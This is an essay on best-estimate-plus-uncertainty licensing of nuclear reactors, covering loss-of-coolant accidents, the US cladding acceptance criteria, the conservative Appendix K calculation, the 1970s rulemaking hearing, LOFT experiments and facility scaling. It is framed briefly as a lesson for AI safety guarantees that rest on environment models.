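# Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty licensing of nuclear reactors, and what it implies for AI safety guarantees that rest on an environment model

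## What a reactor safety analysis has to show

Best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU) is a way of demonstrating that a nuclear reactor is safe. Engineers calculate the course of an accident as realistically as they can, work out how far off the calculation might be, and compare the unfavourable end of the resulting range with a legal limit. In the 1970s the United States required deliberately pessimistic calculations, and it has accepted realistic ones only since 1988. Both approaches address the difficulty that the safety case depends on a model of events that nobody can test in full. Some proposed guarantees for AI systems share this difficulty, because they hold only if a description of the system's surroundings (an environment model, or world model) is right.

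### Why the fuel keeps heating

The fuel of a water-cooled reactor is uranium dioxide pellets inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, with walls less than a millimetre thick. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water at high pressure flows up past the tubes and carries their heat through large pipes to steam generators, and pumps then return it to the reactor. The water also sustains the chain reaction by slowing the neutrons that split further uranium atoms, so the chain reaction stops by itself if the water is lost.

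A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because splitting uranium leaves behind unstable atoms that go on decaying whatever the operators do. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this decay heat is roughly 7% of the earlier power just after shutdown, so a reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70. The share may fall to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day, but it then declines much more slowly and still matters weeks later. In the first seconds of an accident, heat stored in the fuel pellets matters too. At full power the pellets are far hotter than the cladding tubes around them, and when cooling fails their heat spreads into the cladding.

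### The loss-of-coolant accident

The loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) has shaped most of this field. The US federal regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) defines it as a hypothetical accident in which breaks in the cooling circuit let water escape faster than the normal supply can replace it. The definition includes a complete break of the largest pipe, with water pouring out of both ends. Every plant under the rule must have an emergency core cooling system. In a pressurised water reactor, this consists of high-pressure and low-pressure pumps, and accumulators, which are tanks that discharge into the circuit without pumps once the pressure has dropped far enough.

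The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Fuel Behaviour in Loss-of-coolant Accident (LOCA) Conditions* (2009) gives a timeline of the large break. Its figures come mainly from an expert study for the US regulator, so they describe American designs. The break is in a cold leg, a pipe that carries water from a pump back to the reactor vessel.

Blowdown takes up the first 30 seconds, as the pressure collapses and the circuit empties through the break. Within a fraction of a second, steam fills the core, the chain reaction stops, and heat stored in the pellets raises the cladding temperature. Emergency water is already coming in, but much of it flows around the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core, and out of the broken pipe without reaching the fuel. Engineers track the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that any part of the cladding reaches. It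 averages about 1,500°F (815°C) during blowdown.

Refill follows, from about 30 to 40 seconds. The low-pressure pumps start to deliver, and water collects in the bottom of the vessel, below the core. The core has almost no cooling in this period and heats up nearly as if it were insulated. The tubes contain pressurized gas, and with little pressure left outside them, some swell and burst, partly blocking the channels between them.

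Reflood begins at about 40 seconds, when the water reaches the bottom of the core, and lasts until about 200 seconds. The lower parts of the tubes quench, as water touches the metal again and cools it abruptly. The boiling there produces steam and droplets, which cool the upper parts somewhat, though at first not enough to stop their temperature from rising. According to Thermopedia, some of the cladding is too hot at this stage to quench spontaneously, and flow and heat transfer affect each other. That feedback is one reason reflood is hard to calculate. The temperature peaks when the cooling ahead of the advancing water becomes strong enough to stop the rise. The average estimate for that peak is 1,680°F (915°C), and the estimate at the 95% confidence level is 1,975°F (1,080°C).

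The largest break is not always the most dangerous. A small break can let water out faster than the high-pressure pumps replace it while leaving the pressure too high for the accumulators to inject water. The top of the core then slowly boils dry. In calculations for one Westinghouse design, which covered breaks of two to six inches, the three-inch break gave the highest temperature, 1,830°F (1,000°C), nearly 25 minutes into the accident. The US rule therefore requires calculations for enough break sizes and locations to give assurance that the worst case is included.

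### The five criteria

The US rule sets five acceptance criteria, which are conditions that the calculated accident has to meet:

1. The peak cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C).
2. Oxidation may nowhere exceed 17% of the cladding's original thickness, counted as if all the oxygen taken up had turned metal into oxide. If a tube bursts, its inner surface counts too.
3. The hydrogen that the cladding produces by reacting with water or steam may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
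4. The core may change shape only so far as cooling remains possible.
5. After the emergency system has done its first work, the core must stay at an acceptably low temperature, with decay heat removed for as long as the long-lived radioactivity requires.

One purpose of the limits on temperature and oxidation is to prevent runaway oxidation. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, and the reaction releases heat at a rate that rises steeply with temperature. At some point the reaction produces heat faster than the coolant can remove it, and the core may melt. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 exceeded both limits.

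The other is shattering, which can happen when the water returns. Oxygen diffuses through the surface oxide into the metal underneath and makes the outer part of that metal brittle, so only the inner part of the wall still bears load. When water rewets a tube, at roughly 475 to 600°C, the sudden cooling puts the wall under great stress. A tube with too little ductile metal left can break into fragments and spill its fuel, and the debris may obstruct the flow of water needed for further cooling.

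A limit on total oxidation alone could not prevent this. In tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, six samples broke with no ductility after only two minutes at 2,400°F, although more than 65% of their wall thickness was still normally ductile metal. At that temperature, the metal itself can dissolve enough oxygen to become brittle, which according to the experimenters cannot happen at 2,200°F.

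The 17% figure came largely from crushing rings cut from oxidised tubes. No ring that researchers crushed slowly above 135°C proved wholly brittle if its calculated oxidation was below 17%. They calculated oxidation with the Baker-Just equation of 1962, and a more accurate formula would have yielded a threshold below 17% from the same experiments. Switching to the better formula while keeping the 17% limit therefore makes the test easier to pass. Later experiments raised doubts about the figure itself.

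Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, argue that the temperature and oxidation limits both exist to keep the core in a state that water can still cool. They read the two limits as surrogates for coolability, which is harder to calculate, and say regulators kept the fourth criterion partly to guard against unforeseen kinds of failure.

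Most other countries copied the American limits with small changes, such as rounding the temperature limit to 1,200°C. Japan allows 15% oxidation. Germany adds that no more than a tenth of the fuel rods may burst. Canada, however, has no formal limit on cladding temperature or oxidation. Its industry must show instead that the radiation dose to the public stays below a set amount.

### Why the proof is a calculation

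No operator can demonstrate compliance by experiment, because that would mean shearing a main pipe at a working plant with the core at full power. Even that test would cover only one break at one plant under that day's conditions. The US rule therefore applies its limits to calculated values. It uses the term "evaluation model" for everything that goes into the calculation: the computer programs, the assumptions, the input values, and the procedure for using them.

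The core of an evaluation model is a system code, a program that simulates water, steam and heat throughout the reactor's cooling system. The analyst divides the vessel, pipes and pumps into cells, and the code applies conservation of mass, momentum and energy to each cell in small time steps. These laws don't determine how fast heat passes from a hot tube into a mist of droplets, or how strongly fast-moving steam drags water along, so the code calculates such effects with correlations, which are formulas fitted to experiments. Menzel, Sabundjian and colleagues (2016) list RELAP5, TRACE, CATHARE and ATHLET among the codes in use in *Application of Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty (BEPU) Methodology*.

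Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from the Spanish nuclear regulator, writes the relation between such a code and the world as

Y(true) = M(X, C) + D(X)

Here M is the code, X is the set of inputs, such as the reactor's power and the size of the break, and C is the set of parameters that developers tuned to fit data. Y(true) is what would really happen, and D is the difference between that and the code's result. Analysts can vary X and C and see how the result changes. D is harder to determine, because finding its exact value for a given accident would require measurements from that accident.

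The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, last revised in 2019, distinguishes two kinds of checks that keep D in bounds. Verification establishes that the program solves its equations correctly and does what its documentation describes. Validation establishes that the equations adequately describe the real system, which they may not do even in a fully verified program.

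The IAEA says a code should ideally be validated against four kinds of test. Basic tests are simple cases, some with exact solutions. Separate-effects tests isolate one physical process, preferably at full size. Integral tests reproduce most of the relevant processes together, often in a miniature plant. The fourth kind uses measurements from real power stations, taken during commissioning or after operating disturbances. No such measurements exist for a large loss-of-coolant accident, so analysts have to argue from small facilities to a full-size reactor, a step engineers call scaling. The IAEA acknowledges that no scaled facility can represent every relevant phenomenon, and it asks analysts to identify which ones each facility misrepresents. It also warns that the person running the code significantly influences the result, for instance through how they divide the model into cells.

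Mendizábal Sanz points out that validation compares calculated values with real ones, while licensing compares calculated values with limits. The public presumably cares about how real values compare with limits, which can be determined only by combining the two comparisons.

### Conservative, best-estimate, and the mixtures

A conservative analysis uses models and inputs chosen to make the calculated outcome worse than the real one should be. A best-estimate analysis tries to predict what would actually happen. Analysts choose between the two approaches separately for the computer code, the assumptions about which safety equipment works, and the initial and boundary conditions (the state of the plant at the start and the outside influences on it during the accident). The IAEA guidance distinguishes four combinations of these choices.

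| Option | Code | Which safety equipment works | State of the plant and outside influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative | Conservative code | Conservative assumptions | Conservative values |
| 2. Combined | Best-estimate code | Conservative assumptions | Conservative values |
| 3. BEPU | Best-estimate code, with its uncertainty quantified | Conservative assumptions | Best-estimate values with their uncertainty, some of them set unfavourably |
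| 4. Realistic | Best-estimate code | Best-estimate assumptions | Best-estimate values |

Option 1 was the usual approach in the early days, when analysts needed very pessimistic assumptions to make up for limited knowledge. Appendix K, the American list of prescribed models, falls under this option. The IAEA no longer suggests it except where scientific knowledge and experiments are scarce. Option 2 is common for design basis accidents, which a plant must be designed to withstand. It relies on pessimistic inputs to cover the uncertainty of the code itself, and the analyst has to show that they are pessimistic enough to do so.

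Option 3 is BEPU. The analyst identifies the uncertainties in the code and the inputs, quantifies them and combines them statistically, because the parameters are very unlikely to all take their worst values at once. The usual requirement, called 95/95, is at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results meet the criterion. The analyst still normally assumes that some safety equipment has failed, so BEPU is less realistic than its name suggests. The IAEA classes it as conservative, though less so than Options 1 and 2.

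Option 4 drops the quantified uncertainty. It is used to study control system performance and accidents beyond the design basis, not to show that a design basis accident stays within its limits. Menzel and colleagues describe a different fourth option, which keeps the uncertainties and bases equipment availability on probabilistic risk studies.

According to the IAEA, analysts often mix Options 2 and 3 in the table, using realistic inputs where data are plentiful and pessimistic ones where they are scarce.

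### Margin to the limit and hidden margin

People in the nuclear field talk constantly about safety margin, a term that, as Mendizábal Sanz observes, has no universal definition. Much confusion goes away if one splits the distance between the limit and reality into two parts:

limit − real value = (limit − calculated value) + (calculated value − real value)

The first part is the margin to the limit, which anybody can work out from the licensing documents. The second part is hidden margin, the pessimism inside the calculation. Nobody can read it off, because the real value is unknown. In the Spanish book's notation, hidden margin is −D if the inputs are the true ones, and pessimistic inputs add to it. The limit itself may include a further reserve, if the regulator has set it below the point where the cladding would fail.

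Suppose a pessimistic calculation gives 2,150°F for an accident that would really heat the cladding to 1,700°F. The calculation shows a margin of only 50°F to the 2,200°F limit and does not show the other 450°F. In the realistic figures for reflood, the upper estimate of 1,975°F leaves a margin of 225°F. The 295°F between that estimate and the average of 1,680°F is a stated allowance for uncertainty, which a reviewer can examine and dispute.

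US law requires a plant's owner to report to the regulator within 30 days if errors found in the evaluation model and changes made to it alter the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50°F in total. The sizes of the alterations are added regardless of direction, so two large errors that offset each other still trigger the report.

Analysts do not account for hidden margin in this way. It may cover things they never thought of, but it can also be smaller than everybody believes, or negative. The IAEA guidance lists several ways for this to happen. Pessimistic assumptions can cancel one another, as when an assumption that raises the temperature in one phase lowers it in another. An assumption can be pessimistic at the start of an accident and optimistic later. A conservative code can also conceal a phenomenon or put events in the wrong order, which makes the calculation a poor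 guide to how the plant would behave. Too much hidden margin also costs money. *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory and the US regulator, attributes both conservative safety margins and "economic and operational penalties" to the American rules of 1974.

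## The conservative calculation written into law, 1971 to 1974

The American rules of 1974 grew out of small experiments on emergency cooling. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of American reactor regulation, describes four tests that the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran in November and December 1970 on an apparatus called Semiscale. Its core was nine inches (23 cm) long, compared with 144 inches (3.7 m) in a power reactor. The researchers heated the core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure in the vessel held that water back, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. In February 1971 the company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

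This result did not apply directly to power plants, because Semiscale had one cooling loop and a commercial reactor of this type has two to four. So Semiscale's emergency water had fewer routes to the core. The tests were much stronger evidence about the prediction methods, because nobody using them had expected the water to miss the core. One scientist who worked on the tests was fairly sure that engineers could flood a real core, but added that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

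Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also found problems when they heated fuel cladding. Industry tests had indicated that the tubes would swell by no more than 60%, but Oak Ridge found that the swelling might exceed 100%, enough to obstruct the flow of water between them. Manufacturers also held that cladding would survive up to 2,700°F (1,482°C), but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (1,371°C), or 35 minutes at 1,950°F (1,066°C).

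The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In March 1971 its director of regulation, Harold Price, gave a task force under the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer a month to judge the methods for predicting emergency cooling, which was not enough time. Most members thought the cooling systems had been designed conservatively, but some considered the computer programs unproven on key points and wanted more experiments. Hanauer also learned that eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting tests in Idaho were about to lose their jobs, and that the contractor had dismantled the Semiscale apparatus to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. The AEC tried to keep the test results internal until the *Washington Post* reported them on 26 May 1971.

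On 29 June the AEC published interim criteria, which took effect at once. They limited the cladding temperature to 2,300°F (1,260°C) and the share of cladding that could react with water or steam to 1%, and they required cooling before the cladding became brittle. Manufacturers also had to assume that emergency water arriving during blowdown would bypass the core, which meant counting a quarter to a third of the supply as lost. Some plants had to lower their peak power, and estimates of the reduction ranged from 2% to 8%. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so fast mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty plant applications under review, and congressional hearings on licensing were about to open. But the AEC also could not scale the Semiscale result up to a reactor, so it told analysts to assume the worst about the emergency water, and this idea was the basis for what followed.

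### The hearing

The best-known challenge came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race. In July 1971 it reported that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" in a loss-of-coolant accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. Three months later it attacked the interim criteria, arguing that the 2,300°F limit was too high, that the computer codes were "highly inadequate", and that the criteria took for granted that the core would keep its shape.

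The prediction of failure went beyond the evidence, since Semiscale could not show what would happen in a full-size plant. Walker also notes that the July report contained no new technical information. The criticism of the codes and the temperature limit was better supported, because government scientists had the same doubts. William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff did not believe the 2,300°F limit would prevent brittleness under all conditions. In December 1971 the board considering an operating licence for the Indian Point II plant said it lacked the information to grant one.

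By then the AEC had called a public hearing, which opened in January 1972. The hearing ran to 125 days and more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the notice of the final rule, *Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* in the Federal Register (1974). The main participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of electric utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of about 60 organisations and individuals. The Union of Concerned Scientists was the coalition's technical arm. Its account, Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974), calls the hearing a watershed because no earlier public hearing had let outsiders investigate how the AEC arrived at its safety policy.

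The AEC staff gave its side of the proceedings in its *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The intervenors had more than 50 days to question other participants' witnesses, and the staff released internal memoranda that it could have withheld. Besides thirteen witnesses of its own, the staff called five from Oak Ridge and seven from the Aerojet Nuclear Company, which had taken over the work in Idaho. Some of these witnesses disagreed with the staff, at least at first. The staff also put on record the views of two of its members who largely rejected its original position.

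The hearing excluded discussion of what might cause a pipe to break or how likely a break was. The staff argued that the rule assumed a break had already happened, so the only question was whether the emergency system would control it.

The intervenors also sent written questions to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a statutory panel of fifteen experts that reviewed reactor safety for the AEC. The committee acknowledged that certain parts of the pessimistic calculation the AEC had already adopted were not yet "proven to be conservative". It still believed that, with appropriate use of the interim criteria and the other design rules, the reactors of the time could run without undue risk to the public.

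### What Appendix K prescribes

The AEC decided the matter on 28 December 1973 and published the rule a week later. Based on the brittleness experiments in the hearing record, it lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and added the 17% limit on oxidation. The critics largely won on these limits. Owners of operating plants had six months to submit new calculations, and from then on they had to run their plants within the limits those calculations supported.

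The calculation had to follow *Appendix K to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, counts about 40 required and acceptable features in it. The most important concern the heat in the fuel, the water in the vessel, the cooling of the tubes, and which equipment is assumed to work.

The analyst starts with a reactor that has been running at 102% of its licensed power, with the hottest part of the core as far above the average as the plant's operating rules permit. The extra 2% covers error in the instruments that measure power. It raises the calculated temperature, because a more powerful reactor has hotter pellets and more decay heat. (Since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), owners have had the option of a smaller allowance, if they can show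 that it covers their instruments' error.)

The heat stored in the pellets depends on the narrow gap between pellet and tube, which changes as the fuel ages. Pellets can shrink, and fission gases, which conduct heat poorly, collect in the gap. The worse the gap conducts, the hotter the pellet has to be to pass on its heat. The analyst therefore has to find the stage in the fuel's life that gives the highest cladding temperature.

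Appendix K sets decay heat at 1.2 times the values in the American Nuclear Society's draft standard of October 1971, calculated as if the reactor had been running forever. The factor of 1.2 allows for uncertainty in how fast fission products release heat. Assuming endless operation covers any actual operating history, because a longer run leaves more unstable atoms behind. Both raise the calculated temperature. Combined with the 2% added to power, the factor gives 1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224, or about 22% more decay heat than the standard gives at licensed power.

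The tubes add heat when they react with steam. The analyst has to calculate the rate with the Baker-Just equation of 1962, assume that steam never runs short, and let the inside of a burst tube react for at least 1.5 inches (3.8 cm) on either side of the opening. These rules cover uncertainty about how fast the reaction goes and how much steam reaches the metal. They raise the calculated temperature, most of all in the hottest cases, because the reaction speeds up as the metal heats. They offer less protection against the oxidation limit, because the 17% figure is based on the same equation and much of the pessimism cancels out.

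Two items govern how much water is in the vessel. The first is the Moody model, published in 1965, which gives the rate at which a mixture of water and steam escapes through the break. Engineers were unsure how closely a real break would follow the model, so the analyst multiplies its result by a discharge coefficient and repeats the calculation for at least three values of that coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0. The analyst does not assume in advance which value is conservative.

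The other item comes from the Semiscale episode. After a cold-leg break in a pressurised water reactor, the analyst has to subtract all the emergency water that enters the vessel or its inlet pipes while steam is still sweeping water out through the break. The share of this water that reaches the bottom of the vessel is uncertain, and the rule sets it to zero. In the calculation, the vessel therefore refills later and the core spends longer with almost no cooling, which raises the peak temperature.

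The rules on cooling limit when the analyst may assume nucleate boiling, in which bubbles form on a moderately hot surface and break away, carrying off heat very efficiently. If the surface has to shed more heat than the bubbles can remove, a layer of vapour covers it and cooling drops sharply. Once the calculation predicts this at some place on a tube, the analyst may not assume nucleate boiling there again for the rest of blowdown, even if the calculated conditions would justify it. It is uncertain whether water touches the hot metal again in such a violent flow. Assuming that it does not leaves more heat in the fuel when blowdown ends, which raises the calculated temperature.

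A similar rule applies later, when water rises from the bottom of the core. If it rises more slowly than one inch (2.5 cm) per second, the analyst must assume that only steam cools the tubes above it. This raises the calculated temperature because it ignores cooling by droplets in the steam, which was hard to predict. The analyst must also allow for channels narrowed by swollen tubes. At higher speeds, the analyst may use measured cooling rates, such as those from Westinghouse's FLECHT tests on full-length rods.

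The last major item covers equipment reliability. The analyst must find the single failure in the emergency system that would do the most damage, such as the loss of a pump, and assume it has happened. Less water then reaches the core, so the core takes longer to flood and gets hotter.

Some parts of Appendix K are not pessimistic. It calls for realistic formulas for pipe friction, although it also accepts others that are at least as conservative. For the hottest part of the core, the AEC staff replaced a blanket factor of 0.8 on the average flow with a more realistic calculation.

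### The logic of bounding

If every choice in such a calculation overstates the danger, the calculated temperature is higher than the real one, and nobody needs to know by how much. This was useful after 125 days of expert disagreement, because two engineers who could not agree whether droplets remove a tenth or half of the heat could still agree that leaving the droplets out raises the calculated temperature.

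Let T(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) be the peak temperature as a function of all the choices, each scaled so that a larger number is meant to be more dangerous. Suppose the analyst sets every choice at or above its true value. If we move the choices from their true values to these pessimistic ones, one at a time, and no step lowers T, the final temperature is at least as high as the true one.

This argument assumes that the dangerous direction is known for each choice and that pessimistic choices stay pessimistic when combined. Each choice after the first is made in a calculation that already contains pessimistic values, so an engineer who has checked each choice only against realistic conditions has not checked the later ones. The argument also covers only processes that appear in the calculation, though regulators later relied on the calculation's hidden margin to cover some fuel behaviour that the models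 left out.

The Commission explained its decision in a 140-page opinion, and the Federal Register notice summarises where it thought the margin lay. It considered the assumed stored heat possible but unlikely at the moment of an accident, and added that this assumption did not necessarily provide margin over the extreme condition.

The Commission's reasoning on blowdown is the clearest example of bounding. The Commission had evidence that the escaping water would remove more of the stored heat than the prescribed method allowed, but there was no accepted way to calculate the removal more accurately. It kept the pessimistic method, estimating that this probably raised the calculated temperature by several hundred degrees Fahrenheit, and expected most of that increase to carry over to the peak.

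The Commission considered 20% the upper limit of the uncertainty in decay heat, and thought that assuming endless operation at 102% power probably added another 5 to 15%. It expected the Baker-Just equation to add some conservatism but called the amount uncertain. It also counted the 2,200°F limit as a source of margin, because the limit applies to the hottest spot on the hottest rod. If that spot stayed below the limit, the rest of the core would suffer very little damage.

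The sizes of these conservatisms were informed guesses, but a bounding calculation needed them only to err in the safe direction. Later work supported the overall direction. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) cites a study in which removing five of the conservatisms one after another lowered the calculated reflood peak by about 700°F (390°C).

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued over twenty plants licensed under the interim criteria, a case reported in Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973). When the court dismissed the case, they asked the AEC to shut the plants down or reduce their power. The AEC refused, answering that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety and that no regulator could guarantee operation without risk. The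 D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

### Testing the premises on the break flow

The flow through the break is a good test of both premises. A smaller flow can produce hotter fuel than a larger one. After a cold-leg break, the pumps that are still turning push water up through the core while the break draws it down. At some intermediate break flow the two effects nearly cancel, and the water in the core almost stops moving and cools the fuel poorly.

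Because nobody can say in advance which direction is dangerous, Appendix K requires the analyst to search for the highest temperature. If the results suggest that it occurs at a coefficient below 0.6, the analyst has to keep lowering the coefficient until the maximum is found. Appendix K treats the main coolant pumps in a similar way during reflood. The analyst assumes that their rotors have locked if that gives the hotter result, and otherwise that they turn freely.

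The premise about combination does not hold automatically either. Which coefficient is worst depends on how hard the pumps are still pushing and on the rule about lost emergency water, because a slower escape prolongs blowdown and therefore the time during which the calculation treats injected water as lost. The worst coefficient in an Appendix K calculation may therefore not be the worst one in the real plant, and the search covers only the combinations the analyst runs. The calculated temperature is still very likely to be higher than the real one, because other items, such as decay heat and blowdown cooling, have large margins.

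The same problem affects the pressure in the building around the reactor. At low pressure, steam takes up more room and is harder to push out of the core, which slows the rising water. The analyst therefore has to use a low pressure and assume that all the equipment for reducing it works. An engineer checking whether the building itself would hold needs the opposite assumptions, so a value is conservative only in relation to a particular danger.

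The 1974 rule accepted the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation of 1963, a formula for the heat transfer from a tube covered by a layer of vapour. Under some conditions it predicts more cooling than a tube would really get, and the current text bars evaluation models approved after 17 October 1988 from using it under those conditions. Owners with older models could keep using it until changes or corrections lowered their calculated peak temperature by at least 50°F. In effect, the regulator relied on the conservatism in the rest of the calculation to offset a known overestimate of cooling.

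## Experiments that measured the conservatism, and the 1988 rule change

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission could only estimate how much pessimism its prescribed calculation contained. Two experimental programmes later measured much of that pessimism. In Idaho, researchers repeatedly simulated a broken main pipe on a small working reactor. Germany, Japan and the United States meanwhile tracked the emergency water through test rigs that included a full-size reactor vessel. The results led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change the rule in 1988.

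### Breaking the pipe of a working reactor

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, LOFT, was a pressurised water reactor of 50 megawatts (thermal) that engineers built to study what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects* describes it as the only integral research facility with a nuclear core. Other facilities, such as Semiscale, used electric heaters. One of LOFT's cooling loops represented the three unbroken loops of a commercial plant. The other ended in two fast-opening valves, and when the operators opened both, water poured out as it would from the two ends of a severed pipe. The core was 5.5 feet (1.7 m) tall, a little under half the height of a commercial one.

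Three of the large-break tests matter most here. Analysts made the predictions in the table before each test, using best-estimate system codes.

| Test | Date | Core power | Coolant pumps | Predicted peak cladding temperature | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 | 9 December 1978 | 24.9 MW | Left running | Too high (RELAP4) | 961°F (516°C) |
| L2-3 | 12 May 1979 | 36.7 MW | Left running | About 1,275°F (TRAC) and 1,365°F (RELAP4) | 1,186°F (641°C) |
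| L2-5 | 16 June 1982 | 36.0 MW | Off within a second | 1,488°F (RELAP5) | 1,479°F (804°C) |

*Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) describes the second test, in which the hottest rods produced as much heat per metre as rods in a commercial reactor at normal power. About one second after the break, steam covered the tubes of the hottest rods and their temperature rose sharply, peaking at five seconds. By eight seconds water had quenched the whole core, long before any emergency water arrived. The hot rods then dried out again, and the emergency system quenched them permanently at about 54 seconds.

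Only one of the six calculation methods that Reeder compared with the measurement predicted the early quench. It was an experimental version of TRAC with a different criterion for when water can touch hot metal again, and its peak cladding temperature was within about 9°F of the measured one. Four realistic methods gave peaks 90 to 215°F (50 to 120 K) too high. The NRC's evaluation model, WREM, gave a peak of roughly 2,220°F, which was about 1,035°F (575 K) too high and just over the legal limit.

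*Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) attributes the quench to a change in the flow through the break. For about the first three seconds, the water escaping through the broken cold leg was too cool to boil on its way out, and it left very fast. Then hot water from the core reached the break and began to turn to steam as it escaped, which reduced the flow. The pumps were still driving water through the unbroken loop, so more water now entered the vessel than the broken cold leg could carry away. The surplus went down the downcomer and up through the core. An analyst following Appendix K could not take credit for such a quench, because the rule prohibited assuming a return to nucleate boiling.

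Finding out why RELAP4 had missed the quench took longer. Leach and Linebarger considered whether the thermocouples had got wet while the cladding stayed dry, whether the test had started from different conditions than planned, and whether the code had the wrong amount of heat stored in the fuel pellets or the wrong formulas for heat transfer. The main fault was in how the code calculated the flow as the escaping water began to boil. After analysts adjusted two settings for the break flow, the code reproduced the quench in L2-2. With the same settings, it failed to predict the quench in L2-3, although the two tests differed in little except core power.

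L2-5 was an attempt to prevent the early quench. The operators switched off the coolant pumps within a second of the break and disconnected the flywheels that normally keep them turning for a while (Adams 1982, *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-5*). They also delayed the pumped emergency water by 24 to 37 seconds, the delay a plant would face while its diesel generators started. The flow in the core stalled as intended. The lower half of the central fuel assembly heated up and stayed hot, reaching its peak temperature at 28.5 seconds. Emergency water had quenched the core by 65 seconds, and no rod burst.

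The predicted peak temperature for L2-5, the one number that the law limits, was only 9°F off, less than the 13 K (23°F) uncertainty that the NRC's later data report gives for the measured peak. But the code was wrong about much of what led to that peak. It placed the peak at about 7 seconds, more than 20 seconds too early. It predicted that the bottom of the vessel would refill 14 seconds later than it did, and that water would rise through the core at less than half the measured speed. It also missed a partial quench from the top.

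One stated aim of L2-5 was to show that the Appendix K assumptions remain conservative even without the early quench. An experiment with that aim deserves some suspicion, but the researchers had deliberately made the conditions unfavourable, and the cladding could have become hotter than it did. Its temperature still stayed about 720°F below the limit. A review published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also concludes from LOFT's large-break tests as a group that the assumptions are conservative, for the range of conditions the tests covered.

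LOFT also tested the harshest assumption in Appendix K, that all emergency water entering before the end of blowdown is lost. In L2-3 the accumulators opened at 16 seconds. Water began to flow down the downcomer at 18 seconds and had filled the bottom of the vessel by 35 seconds, five seconds before blowdown ended. In L2-2 the bottom was full nine seconds before blowdown ended. Reeder found that the loss of water hardly depended on core power, since tests without nuclear heat had given similar results. But LOFT's vessel was small, so these tests did not settle the question Semiscale had left open in 1970, whether emergency water would get past the steam in a downcomer many times larger.

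### Why a small facility cannot copy a large one

Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues (2016), in *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling*, a state-of-the-art report for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, review the ways of designing a small facility so that it reproduces the dominant phenomena of the plant. The usual recipe for integral facilities is power-to-volume scaling. Suppose a facility is to be 1/S of the size of the plant:

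1. Divide the core's power and the volume of water by S. Each kilogram of water then receives as much heat per second as in the plant, so pressure and temperature should change at the same pace.
2. Keep the heights. Gravity pushes the emergency water into the core, and the pressure under a column of water depends on its height.
3. Divide the flow areas by S, because volume is height times area. Steam and water then move up and down at the same speed as in the plant, since both the flow and the area have shrunk by S.

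LOFT's designers followed this recipe in part. They scaled volumes and flow areas, as far as practical, by the ratio of LOFT's 50 megawatts to the 3,000 of a typical large plant, or 1 to 60, according to WorldWideScience's *LOFT/L3-, Loss of Fluid Test, 7. NRC L3 Small Break LOCA Experiment*. The short core departed from step 2.

Reducing a reactor's volume while keeping its full height distorts its shape. If the flow area shrinks by a factor of S, the width shrinks only by the square root of S. A full-height copy at 1/20 of the volume is therefore about 4.5 times narrower than the plant, like a long pipe. Its wall area falls by a factor of about 4.5 and its water volume by 20, so each litre of water touches about 4.5 times as much hot metal. Bubbles and droplets stay about the same size as in the plant.

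Shrinking every length by the same factor would preserve the shape but shorten the column of water that drives the flow. Water moving at the same speed would also cross the vessel sooner, while a fuel pellet of ordinary thickness would release its heat as slowly as before.

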